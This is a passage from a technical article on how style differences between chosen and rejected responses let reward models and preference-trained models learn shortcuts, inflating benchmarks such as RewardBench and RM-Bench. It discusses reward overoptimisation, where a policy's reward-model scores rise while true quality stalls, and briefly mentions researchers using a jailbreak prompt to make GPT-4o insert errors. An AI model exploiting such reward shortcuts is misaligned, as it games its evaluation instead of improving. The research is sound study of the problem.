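$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the margin according to a reward model. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. The last term, $p_\Delta$, is the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the target model before training.

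Suppose the reward margin between a Canberra answer and a Sydney answer is 1.5, so the numerator is 0.32. If only the city differs and the log-probabilities are 2 apart, the DCRM is 0.32/4, or 0.08. If the rejected response is instead "Great question! That would be Sydney!", the edit distance might be 8 and the log-probability gap 6, which lowers the DCRM to 0.02.

Huang and Goyal computed the score for five datasets and trained LLaMA-2-7B on each. Its AlpacaEval win rate before training was 12.6%:

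| Who wrote the responses | Edit distance | Reward margin | DCRM × 100,000 | AlpacaEval after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 427 | 0.028 | 4.5 | 22.4% |
| Gemma | 370 | 0.017 | 2.9 | 15.9% |
| Mistral | 526 | 0.021 | 1.6 | 15.5% |
| Gemma and Mistral, labelled by a reward model | 542 | 0.020 | 1.1 | 14.1% |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 0.010 | 0.4 | 13.3% |

Across a larger set of training runs, DCRM correlated with the gain on AlpacaEval at 0.59. Edit distance alone correlated at −0.51 and the log-probability gap at −0.55, so the full formula predicts the gain only slightly better than a plain measure of distance.

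The last two rows show a limitation of DCRM. They use the same responses, so both distances are identical, and the DCRM falls only because the reward model disagrees with about 30% of the fixed labels. The formula does not account for the fact that the generator now predicts every label. A purely stylistic difference can also raise the score if the reward model favours length or formatting.

### Predicting the label without the prompt

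A more direct test is to train a classifier to pick the chosen response without seeing the prompt. The idea comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a popular dataset for this task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on those hypotheses alone. It got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

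The classifier could do this because the workers took shortcuts. They often made a hypothesis false by adding a word such as "nobody", and true by replacing "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose example included both "animals" and "outdoors". A prompt that asks a language model for a wrong answer could produce similar patterns in its responses. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended that future dataset reports include it.

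A developer can train the classifier on single responses labelled "chosen" or "rejected", then measure how often it scores the chosen response higher in pairs from new prompts. Random guessing would do so in 50% of pairs.

The classifier can also help test a trained model. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. A similar drop for a reward model would suggest that it uses the same cues as the classifier, but the drop could also occur because the hard pairs have more wrong labels or smaller differences in quality.

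A classifier that picks the chosen response without seeing the prompt isn't always using a style shortcut, because a response alone can reveal its quality. For example, a classifier built on a pretrained language model may identify "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false without seeing the question. This differs from natural language inference, where a hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the label.

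Restricting the classifier to features that carry little content reduces this problem. Ma and colleagues trained one classifier on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and another on five measures that included length and punctuation. Neither classifier exceeded 65% accuracy in any of the three topic areas, and Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the pairs.

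That conclusion seems too strong. The description suggests that the classifiers judged responses one at a time, whereas reward models compare two. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, 65% accuracy on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs. Most of the reward models that Ma and colleagues tested scored between 60% and 75%, so a classifier that counts function words might do about as well. The reward models could therefore be using function words too, though similar accuracy doesn't show that they are.

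Developers can run a similar test on an existing reward model by deleting the prompt and scoring the responses again. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the problem statement barely changed the scores of leading reward models, while changing numbers in the solution or disrupting its reasoning changed them substantially. These reward models seem to check whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question, which is a shortcut that isn't based on style.

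### Identifying the generator

A source classifier predicts which model wrote a response. To build one, a developer collects answers from each model to the same prompts, trains a classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Sun and colleagues did this with 11,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their classifier identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

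The differences go beyond length and layout. For four smaller open models, classifier accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text. Even after Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and shuffled the words, a new classifier was right 88.9% of the time. With only the first token, accuracy was still about 50%. These remaining differences may explain why matching length and removing list symbols did so little in *More is Less*.

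Generators from the same family are harder to distinguish. Accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen 2.5 (chance is 25%) and 63% to 86% between two sizes. When the same Llama model wrote all the answers with different sampling methods, accuracy in telling two methods apart was 50% to 60% (chance is 50%). Taking both responses from one model under the same prompt therefore removes nearly all of the differences that reveal a response's source.

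An identifiable generator matters only if it predicts the label. Suppose a classifier works out which of two generators wrote which response with probability $a$, and the first generator wrote the chosen response in a share $q$ of the pairs. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labels, guessing the label from the predicted generator succeeds with probability

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished Gemma 2 9B's outputs from those of a slightly later version of Huang and Goyal's Mistral model with 99.9% accuracy. At that accuracy, cues about which model wrote a response predict its label almost as well as knowing the model would.

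A source classifier can also test the target model's answers. If they look more like the chosen generator's after preference training, the model has picked up some of that generator's style. Sun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Huang and Goyal also saw style transfer after DPO with fixed labels. The chosen responses contained more emojis, and the trained model's answers reflected this difference. But a model can pick up a style and become more accurate at the same time, so this test can't show that style replaced correctness.

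### Cutting off the end of each response

If a reward model learns just as much from the openings of responses, it may not need to read the rest. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut every response in three preference datasets to its first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% and trained Gemma-2B reward models on what remained. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
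|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |

With the first 40% of each response, accuracy rose for two datasets and fell by 2 points for the third. Changes within some categories were larger. On the Skywork data, accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning and fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat. Qi and colleagues also ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Skywork pairs. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.5% to 24.9% both with full responses and with only the first 40%.

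These results show that the openings contain much of the information that predicts the label, but that information isn't necessarily stylistic. In Qi and colleagues' example, which asks whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, both responses state their answer in the first sentence. Cutting by percentage also preserves length differences, because 40% of a long response is still longer than 40% of a short one.

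A stricter version of the test would cut both responses to the same number of tokens, ending before either states its answer. If a classifier could still predict the label, it could not be relying on length or the final answer. Early reasoning might still differ in quality, so the test works best on short factual questions, where little reasoning comes before the answer.

### Why high separability isn't enough

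If a classifier reaches 95% accuracy, the chosen and rejected responses are easy to separate, but the classifier could be using either style or quality. If every chosen response is correct and every rejected one is wrong, a perfect fact-checker would reach 100%. The near-perfect classifier in *More is Less* therefore doesn't prove a shortcut, because it could have been detecting refusals. Even in Personalized RewardBench, whose pairs are meant to be equal in general quality, people rated the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on five-point scales for factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

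A reward model can learn a style shortcut even when a classifier can barely tell chosen from rejected responses by style. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a reward model learned to prefer lists from added pairs that made up 0.7% of its training data. A cue that perfectly predicts the label in 0.7% of pairs, and is absent from the rest, raises a classifier's accuracy only from 50% to 50.35%.

To learn what a model relies on, a developer has to change one property of the responses while keeping the others fixed.

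### Rewriting both responses

One test is to have a third model paraphrase both responses and then score the paraphrases with the trained model. If accuracy drops sharply, the trained model probably relied on the original wording. Before scoring, someone has to check that the paraphrases kept the original claims, including the false ones. A paraphrasing model might correct "Sydney" to "Canberra", and accuracy would then drop because the pair no longer contained an error.

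Ma and colleagues ran this test on their benchmark by rewriting every response with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The changes in accuracy for six reward models ranged from −2.1 to +0.8 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models don't depend on superficial cues.

The small changes are evidence against a dependence on exact wording, but Ma and colleagues' check that the rewriting removed the cue is weak. Their reported word overlap between the two responses fell from 0.40 to 0.34, so the chosen and rejected responses became less alike. Rerunning the function-word classifier on the paraphrases would have been more informative. The starting accuracies also don't match the paper's main results. For example, Skywork-V2-8B scores 62.0% in this comparison but averages 68.5% in the main results, a far larger gap than any change from paraphrasing.

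The six reward models also weren't trained on pairs from this benchmark, so the test is about whether preferring certain wording raises a model's benchmark score. To find out what a model has learned from mismatched training pairs, a developer would have to paraphrase held-out pairs from the same generators and score them with that model.

Paraphrasing may also leave some of the source's style in place. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the five chatbots' answers, and a new classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original chatbot 91.4% of the time. The cues it used may differ from those a reward model learned from the original text, so paraphrasing could still remove the shortcut the reward model relies on.

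The wording of the paraphrase prompt matters too. *reWordBench* (2025), which applies 28 kinds of change to RewardBench's inputs, asks for paraphrases "while maintaining the style". These paraphrases test whether a reward model is stable when the wording changes, but they can't show how it responds to a change in style.

### Changing who writes the errors

If a model has learned the habits of one error-writing generator, it should do worse on errors from another. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this with scientific peer reviews in *HalluPeer*. They used Qwen3-32B to rewrite sentences in human-written reviews so that they made false claims about the paper under review. They then fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-32B to detect the altered reviews and tested it on errors written by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. This was supervised training, not preference training, but a detector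 can learn the same kind of shortcut.

The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, barely changed when a different model produced the errors. For whole NeurIPS conference reviews, it was 89.8 with Qwen's errors, 87.8 with Mistral's and 91.7 with Llama's. Lin and colleagues conclude that the detector recognises false claims rather than merely exploiting quirks of wording.

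The result makes it unlikely that the detector depends on habits unique to Qwen. But in training and in both new test sets, people wrote the unaltered sentences and a language model wrote every altered one, so a detector that had learned to recognise machine-written sentences would also pass. The new generators also followed the same instructions, so they may have left similar traces.

Language models seem to share such traces. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on hypotheses written by one language model, without the premises. The classifiers did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on the human-written ones in SNLI. A useful control would be to have the error-writing model also rewrite some correct sentences without changing their meaning. If the detector flagged those too, it would be responding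 to the rewriting.

Naturally occurring errors avoid the problem because nobody inserted them. Two experts read 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews for Lin and colleagues and found 20 with false claims about the paper under review. A detector trained only on artificial errors from another conference, ICLR, found all 20.

Qwen3-32B had already found 19 of the 20 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning more clearly reduced false alarms, which fell from 29.5% of the error-free reviews to 22.1%. On artificial NeurIPS data, the same detector's published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 13%, so it was less accurate on real reviews. The test shows that the detector can recognise real errors, but it provides little evidence about whether the detector learned this from the artificial ones.

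### Crossing generator with correctness

A stronger test separates the two cues by collecting correct and wrong answers from both generators. Suppose generator A wrote every chosen response in the training data and generator B wrote every rejected one. The audit then has four steps:

1. Sample several answers from each generator to new prompts whose answers can be checked.
2. Grade the answers, and keep the prompts for which each generator gave at least one correct and one wrong answer.
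3. Score one answer of each kind with the trained model. For a DPO model, the score is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$.
4. Compare the average scores in the four cells.

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. The first shows the average scores from a reward model:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A (always chosen in training) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
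| Generator B (always rejected in training) | 0.4 | −0.4 |

A correct answer scores 0.8 higher than a wrong one from the same generator, so the model has learned something about correctness. But an answer from A scores 2.2 higher than an equally correct one from B. When A is wrong and B is right, the wrong answer scores 1.8 and the correct one 0.4, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct answer only a 20% chance of being preferred. If the generator had no effect on the scores, that chance would be 69%.

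The generator effect may include real differences in quality. Even when both are correct, A's answer may be clearer than B's, and A's wrong answers may be nearer to the truth. The developer therefore needs a control model, trained on the same prompts but with pairs in which the generator doesn't predict the label. The second table converts the scores above into chances of ranking the correct answer higher, and adds such a control:

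| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Model trained on mixed sources | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 95% | 84% |
| A | A | 69% | 79% |
| B | B | 69% | 79% |
| B | A | 20% | 72% |

The control's accuracy falls by 12 points from the first row, where the cues agree, to the last, where they conflict. Differences in quality between the generators could explain that drop. The accuracy of the model trained on mixed sources falls by 75 points, and the extra 63 points suggest that it relies on the generator's style. This model would look better than the control on an ordinary held-out test set, because the set would contain only pairs like those in the first row.

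The audit doesn't need to be large, since 200 prompts give a margin of error of about 6 points on the 20% figure. Finding the answers can be harder. If A is wrong 5% of the time, 16 samples per prompt will include a wrong answer for at most 56% of prompts, and for fewer if its errors cluster on the hardest questions. If a very strong generator is paired with a very weak one, the conflicting cells may be almost empty.

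Some existing data already contains such conflicts. *Style over Substance*, for example, includes pairs in which a person preferred the usually weaker model's description. Even an untrained judge usually chose the stronger model's description in those pairs, so the control matters.

When nobody can grade the answers, developers can compare how several reward models score the same ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used this approach to check whether reward models favour text from the language model on which they were built. Because every reward model scores the same answers, quality alone can't explain why one scores a generator's answers higher than the others do. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each slightly favoured answers from their own family. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers from a Tulu model, also favoured Tulu's answers more than those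 trained on Skywork's data did. This is consistent with reward models learning to favour the generators in their training pairs, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

The four-cell audit measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two generators, but it does not identify which feature the model uses. To find out, a developer has to vary one feature at a time, as the benchmark RM-Bench does with a grid of correctness and style, or add an artificial cue to the training data and check whether the model learns it.

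## Whether style artifacts inflate benchmark scores

Style can raise a benchmark score in three ways without any gain in correctness. First, style may predict the right answer in the test pairs, so a reward model can score well by recognising it. Second, the training and test pairs may come from the same generators, so a stylistic preference learned in training also works on the test. Third, a language model that judges free-form answers may favour the style that training taught. Most of the evidence concerns the test pairs, and the best-studied case is the mathematics section of RewardBench.

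### RewardBench's mathematics pairs

RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the chosen response in a pair above the rejected one. In the mathematics section, people wrote the correct solutions, while the wrong ones came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback.

The human and GPT-4 solutions differ in length and format. People often skip steps they can do in their heads. For a problem that asks for the smallest number that gives a perfect cube when multiplied by 240, the human solution takes two short steps, while GPT-4's takes eight. As *reWordBench* points out, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and every wrong one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A program could therefore score 100% by checking only for the box.

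Leading reward models scored above 95% on these pairs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) built a replacement, RewardMATH, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. GPT-4 rewrote each human solution step by step, and other models supplied nine wrong solutions per problem. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. According to *AceMath* (2024), which tested its own reward models on both benchmarks, most reward models score about 30% or less on RewardMATH.

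The fall from 95% to 30% exaggerates the effect of style, because guessing gives 50% with two solutions and 10% with ten. RewardMATH also gives no credit for ties. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, most language models that graded the solutions scored close to zero, because they gave right and wrong solutions the same grade.

### Separating style from difficulty

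In a follow-up, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 versions of the test. They ran 14 reward models on each, using the same 500 problems. Nine of these models give a whole solution one score. The other five are process reward models, which score each step. The table shows accuracy on five of the versions, with GPT-4o as the rewriter:

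| Reward model | Human solution against GPT-4's | Rewritten solution against GPT-4's | Human solution against one from a pool | Rewritten solution against one from a pool | Rewritten solution against nine from a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 98.1% | 66.4% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 75.1% | 37.3% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 89.3% | 98.6% | 27.8% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
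| Oasst-Pythia-1.4B | 95.1% | 20.2% | 79.5% | 50.6% | 7.0% |
| Average of the nine single-score models | 86.5% | 73.6% | 63.5% | 62.1% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 59.4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The first column uses RewardBench-style pairs, and the last uses a RewardMATH-style test. The average for the single-score models falls by 67 points between the two columns. Changing both solutions but keeping a single comparison, where guessing would still give 50%, accounts for about 24 of those points. Adding eight more wrong solutions accounts for the other 43.

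Oasst-Pythia shows the clearest sign of a shortcut. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solution and nothing else changed. The human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, and Kim and colleagues suspect a length bias. GRM-Llama3 seems to have the opposite bias. It picked the human solution over a wrong one from the pool only 28% of the time, but picked the rewritten version 69% of the time. The same artifact can therefore inflate one reward model's score and lower another's.

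Four of the five process reward models did better on pairs of a rewritten solution and a wrong one from the pool than on pairs like RewardBench's, and their average rose from 54% to 69%. The pool's errors were therefore not harder to recognise than GPT-4's for every kind of reward model. This is evidence against the explanation that harder errors, rather than a shortcut, caused the lower scores.

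### Whether the scores predict useful reward models

A benchmark score matters to developers because they use it to choose a reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore checked which versions of the test predict how well a reward model guides another model, called the policy. In one check, the policy writes $n$ solutions to each problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As $n$ grows, the reward model's scores for its picks keep rising, while the true quality of the picks may level off or fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Kim and colleagues measure it as

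$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k \lvert f(x) - g(x)\rvert\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f$ is a curve fitted to the true reward of the picks, such as their accuracy, and $g$ is a curve fitted to the reward model's scores. The variable $x$ is the square root of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ and measures how strongly the selection favors high scores, and $k$ is the largest value of $x$. If the two curves coincide, $\gamma$ is zero.

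With MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, accuracy on pairs like RewardBench's explained 3% of the variation in $\gamma$ between reward models. Accuracy on rewritten solutions, each compared with one wrong solution from the pool, explained 82%. With nine wrong solutions instead of one, accuracy explained 94%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using different responses rather than from making the test harder to pass by guessing.

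The difference is large enough to mislead a developer. On pairs like RewardBench's, Oasst-Pythia scores 95% and Qwen's process reward model scores 66%. But when each model selected from 64 solutions generated by the same policy, Oasst-Pythia's selections were correct 26% of the time, compared with 53% for the Qwen model.

Results for policies trained by reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. The published scores cover ten reward models used to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The reward models' accuracy on pairs like RewardBench's explains less than 1% of the variation in the trained policies' accuracy, while their accuracy on the rewritten pairs explains 73% with one wrong solution and 67% with nine. These figures are uncertain because the trained policies all scored between 26% and 30% on 500 problems, and some of those differences are probably noise.

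Even without a style artifact, a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the performance of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. But this general weakness can't explain why the correlation improves so much when only the test responses change.

### Rewriting RewardBench without changing its answers

The evidence about answer formats is more direct. *reWordBench* swapped the formats of the correct and wrong solutions, so that the correct one ended with "# Answer" and the wrong one with a box. This alone lowered one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. With no difference in format, its accuracy would probably lie between these figures, because after the swap the format cue points to the wrong solution.

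The researchers applied 28 kinds of change to ten leading reward models' inputs, including paraphrases, typing errors and renamed variables in code. None of these changes should affect which response is better. Every model lost accuracy, and some did worse than guessing. Among the seven conventional reward models, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

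Not all of these losses reveal a style artifact. One change adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. Another encodes the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. A reward model that fails these tests is brittle, but its original score didn't necessarily depend on style.

Paraphrasing is closer to a test of style. For a reward model that the researchers trained themselves, it cost much less than the other changes in most categories:

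| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Points lost after paraphrasing | Average points lost after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

Some of the loss after paraphrasing may come from changes in meaning, because Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. Personalized RewardBench, by contrast, passed Ma and colleagues' own paraphrasing test.

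The researchers then trained a second reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. It did worse than the first on all four original categories, scoring 90.5% instead of 93.6% on chat, for example, but after the 28 changes it did better on every category except safety. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, or picked answers for further training, the second model's results won up to 59% of comparisons. A developer who compared the two on RewardBench alone would have chosen the wrong one. The judge in those comparisons was again Llama 3 70B, so it may have favoured a reward model trained on its own paraphrases.

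### RM-Bench's grid of styles

Another way to remove the artifact is to have one model write both responses and vary their style on purpose. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write nearly all the responses in *RM-Bench*. In mathematics and coding, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one correct and one wrong. For factual questions, they used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o add an error to a correct answer, and people checked that the error was there. The main exception is harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusals but an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

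GPT-4o's usual answers are detailed and use Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had it produce two more versions of each answer, a detailed one in plain text and a short summary. With three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one, each prompt gives nine pairs:

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
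|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A preference for detail and formatting helps on easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, but leads to the wrong answer on hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, notes that a reward model that scores responses by their content should do well on all three kinds of pair.

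The best reward models of 2024 did not. The table shows four of the 20 with the highest averages:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

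The Skywork model had the highest average. Its accuracy on a benchmark with only easy pairs would have been 89%, about 14 points higher than when both answers have the same style. On hard pairs it did slightly worse than guessing overall, and in mathematics it was right only 28% of the time.

The hard score isn't enough on its own. The SOLAR model did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, probably because it favours short answers. A developer can also raise the hard score without making a reward model better at finding errors. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing debiasing methods consistently raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, so part of the gain on hard pairs may come from a weaker preference for long answers.

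RM-Bench scores have risen since 2024. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to list the differences between two answers and set aside superficial ones before choosing. It averages 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. ArmoRM, an older reward model, averages only 67.7%, although it has the highest RewardBench score in their comparison (90.4%). The 76.1% may not be the best score, because the comparison omits the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) series, which includes a model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). These averages also combine all nine pairings, so they don't show how much accuracy still depends on style.

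RM-Bench seems to predict the quality of trained policies better than RewardBench, but the evidence is weak. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained with them, in mathematics, coding and safety. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, and neither differed significantly from zero. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for coding, which may have raised RM-Bench's correlation.

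Kim and colleagues question whether a grid of styles is the right remedy. They rebuilt RM-Bench's mathematics section, and accuracy on it explained 41% of the variation in overoptimisation. When they kept GPT-4o's correct answers in three styles but took the wrong ones from many models, the figure rose to 68%. Length differences within the grid don't seem to explain its lower figure, because using only same-style pairs reduced it further, to 34%. They argue that three versions of one answer offer too little variety, since a reward model has to judge many kinds of error in practice. A benchmark therefore seems to need varied generators for both correct and wrong answers, so that no single style identifies the correct ones.

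### Model-written wrong answers in other benchmarks

Hallucination benchmarks may have the same fault. They test whether a model can recognise false or unsupported statements, and a language model often writes the false ones. In *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote them. Each question-answering item has a passage of background knowledge, a question, a right answer and a hallucinated one. The paper describes the hallucinated samples as highly similar to the true ones.

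ChatGPT's false answers in HaluEval could still differ in length from the true ones, which could let a detector do well without checking any facts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length was a surprisingly good sign of hallucination in models' answers to three other sets of questions. Researchers could test for this in HaluEval by measuring how often length alone identifies the hallucinated answer, and then comparing detectors on pairs of equal length.

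The problem also depends on how researchers use the data. *CHORD* (2026) gives a model only the passage and the question, then tests whether a detector can recognise when the model's own answer is unsupported. It uses HaluEval's hallucinated answer only as a reference for grading, so a difference in style between ChatGPT's false answers and the true ones can't directly help the detector.

Image-caption benchmarks had a similar fault, although simple rules had produced most of their wrong captions. In these benchmarks, a model must choose between a correct caption for an image and a wrong one, such as the same caption with two words swapped. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that text-only models could beat leading image-and-text models on these benchmarks, because many of the wrong captions were implausible or ungrammatical. They used ChatGPT to write more fluent wrong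 captions, then filtered the pairs so that text-only models gained no advantage.

*SugarCrepe* also tested image-and-text models that researchers had trained on wrong captions made by similar rules. The reported gains from this training were large on the older benchmarks but much smaller on the new pairs. The models had apparently learned in part to recognise rule-made captions.

### Training and test pairs from the same generators

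Evidence of this kind is scarcer for preference training. The risk of inflated scores is greatest when developers measure progress on pairs from their own training data, because any style cue in the training pairs is then also in the evaluation pairs. In the counselling study, the target model learned to rank most training pairs correctly, but its own replies hardly changed.

Public benchmarks can also overlap with training data in less obvious ways. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) suggests that the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics section favour reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. This is plausible because GPT-4 wrote the section's wrong solutions, but the paper does not measure the advantage. It still uses RewardBench, but notes that scores on it are close to the maximum.

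Sharing a generator doesn't always raise scores. In *HalluPeer*, the detector trained on Qwen's errors did about as well on errors from two other models, though all three models may leave similar traces. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models showed only a slight preference for responses from their own family.

### Scorers that favour a style

A scorer doesn't have to be a language model to reward style. Many tests of hallucination detectors decide whether an answer is correct with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely its sequence of words matches a reference answer. If the score is below 0.3, the answer counts as hallucinated. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and a model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Only one of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. The combined score is

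$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 1}{\frac{1}{6} + 1} \approx 0.29$$

The correct answer is labelled a hallucination because it is a full sentence. A detector that flags long answers will agree with such labels even if it cannot recognise errors.

*The Illusion of Progress* measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random correct one. On one set of questions answered by a Mistral model, a detector based on the model's uncertainty scored 0.85 with correctness labels from ROUGE, but only 0.58 with labels from GPT-4o mini. Guessing would score 0.50. Simple measures of answer length performed about as well as much more complicated detectors. For answers from a Llama model, however, the same uncertainty-based detector's average over three question sets was almost identical with both kinds of labels, at 0.72 with ROUGE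 and 0.73 with GPT-4o mini.

Language models that judge answers avoid this mistake, but they often favor long and heavily formatted answers. Liu and colleagues looked at whether that preference carries over from reward models to the policies trained on them. They compared each policy's score on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers, with and without a correction for length and Markdown. The correction lowered scores less for policies whose reward models did well on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. This suggests that the gains from training on a style-biased reward model partly depend on the judge's bias toward long, formatted answers, but the comparison covers only four reward models.

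Style artifacts could inflate benchmark scores by a large amount, since some of the training data in *AIR* and *Olmo 3* sharply raised a judge's scores while lowering scores on other benchmarks. Neither experiment rescored the answers with the same content but without their new style, so neither shows how much of the gain came from style.

The case is weaker still for tests with known answers, such as GSM8K, because a judge's preferences don't affect the score. If a change of style, such as writing out more steps, raises the score there, the improvement is real because the model solves more problems.

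## Whether mismatched pairs can be repaired

A developer with mismatched pairs can change the responses, or keep them and change how training uses them. The simplest repair removes one visible style difference. Olmo 3's developers limited length differences with some success, but in *More is Less*, matching lengths and stripping list symbols did little to improve safety. Researchers have therefore looked for repairs that address many style differences at once, including differences nobody has identified.

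### Revising the target model's answer

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions) in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The target model answers a prompt, and a stronger model improves that answer while changing as little as possible. The original answer is the rejected response and the revision is the chosen one.

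In their example, the prompt contained a table of five restaurants, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct counted two in Paris when there were three. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the count and kept the outline, but it also added a line about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Its instructions called for clarity, correctness and engagement, so a revision could change the tone as well as the facts.

To test whether the small difference between the responses matters, the researchers built a second dataset, Stronger Preferred. The rejected response is again the target model's answer, but GPT-4 Turbo writes the chosen one from scratch. In two other datasets, GPT-4 Turbo or an earlier judge chose between two finished answers, both from the target model or both from UltraFeedback's pool. All four datasets used 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

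The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 41.5% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows changes in percentage points. For MixEval-Hard, it gives the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training:

| Pairs | Training loss | MixEval-Hard, June | MixEval-Hard, August | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
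| CLAIR | DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 | +2.65 |
| CLAIR | APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 | +5.08 |
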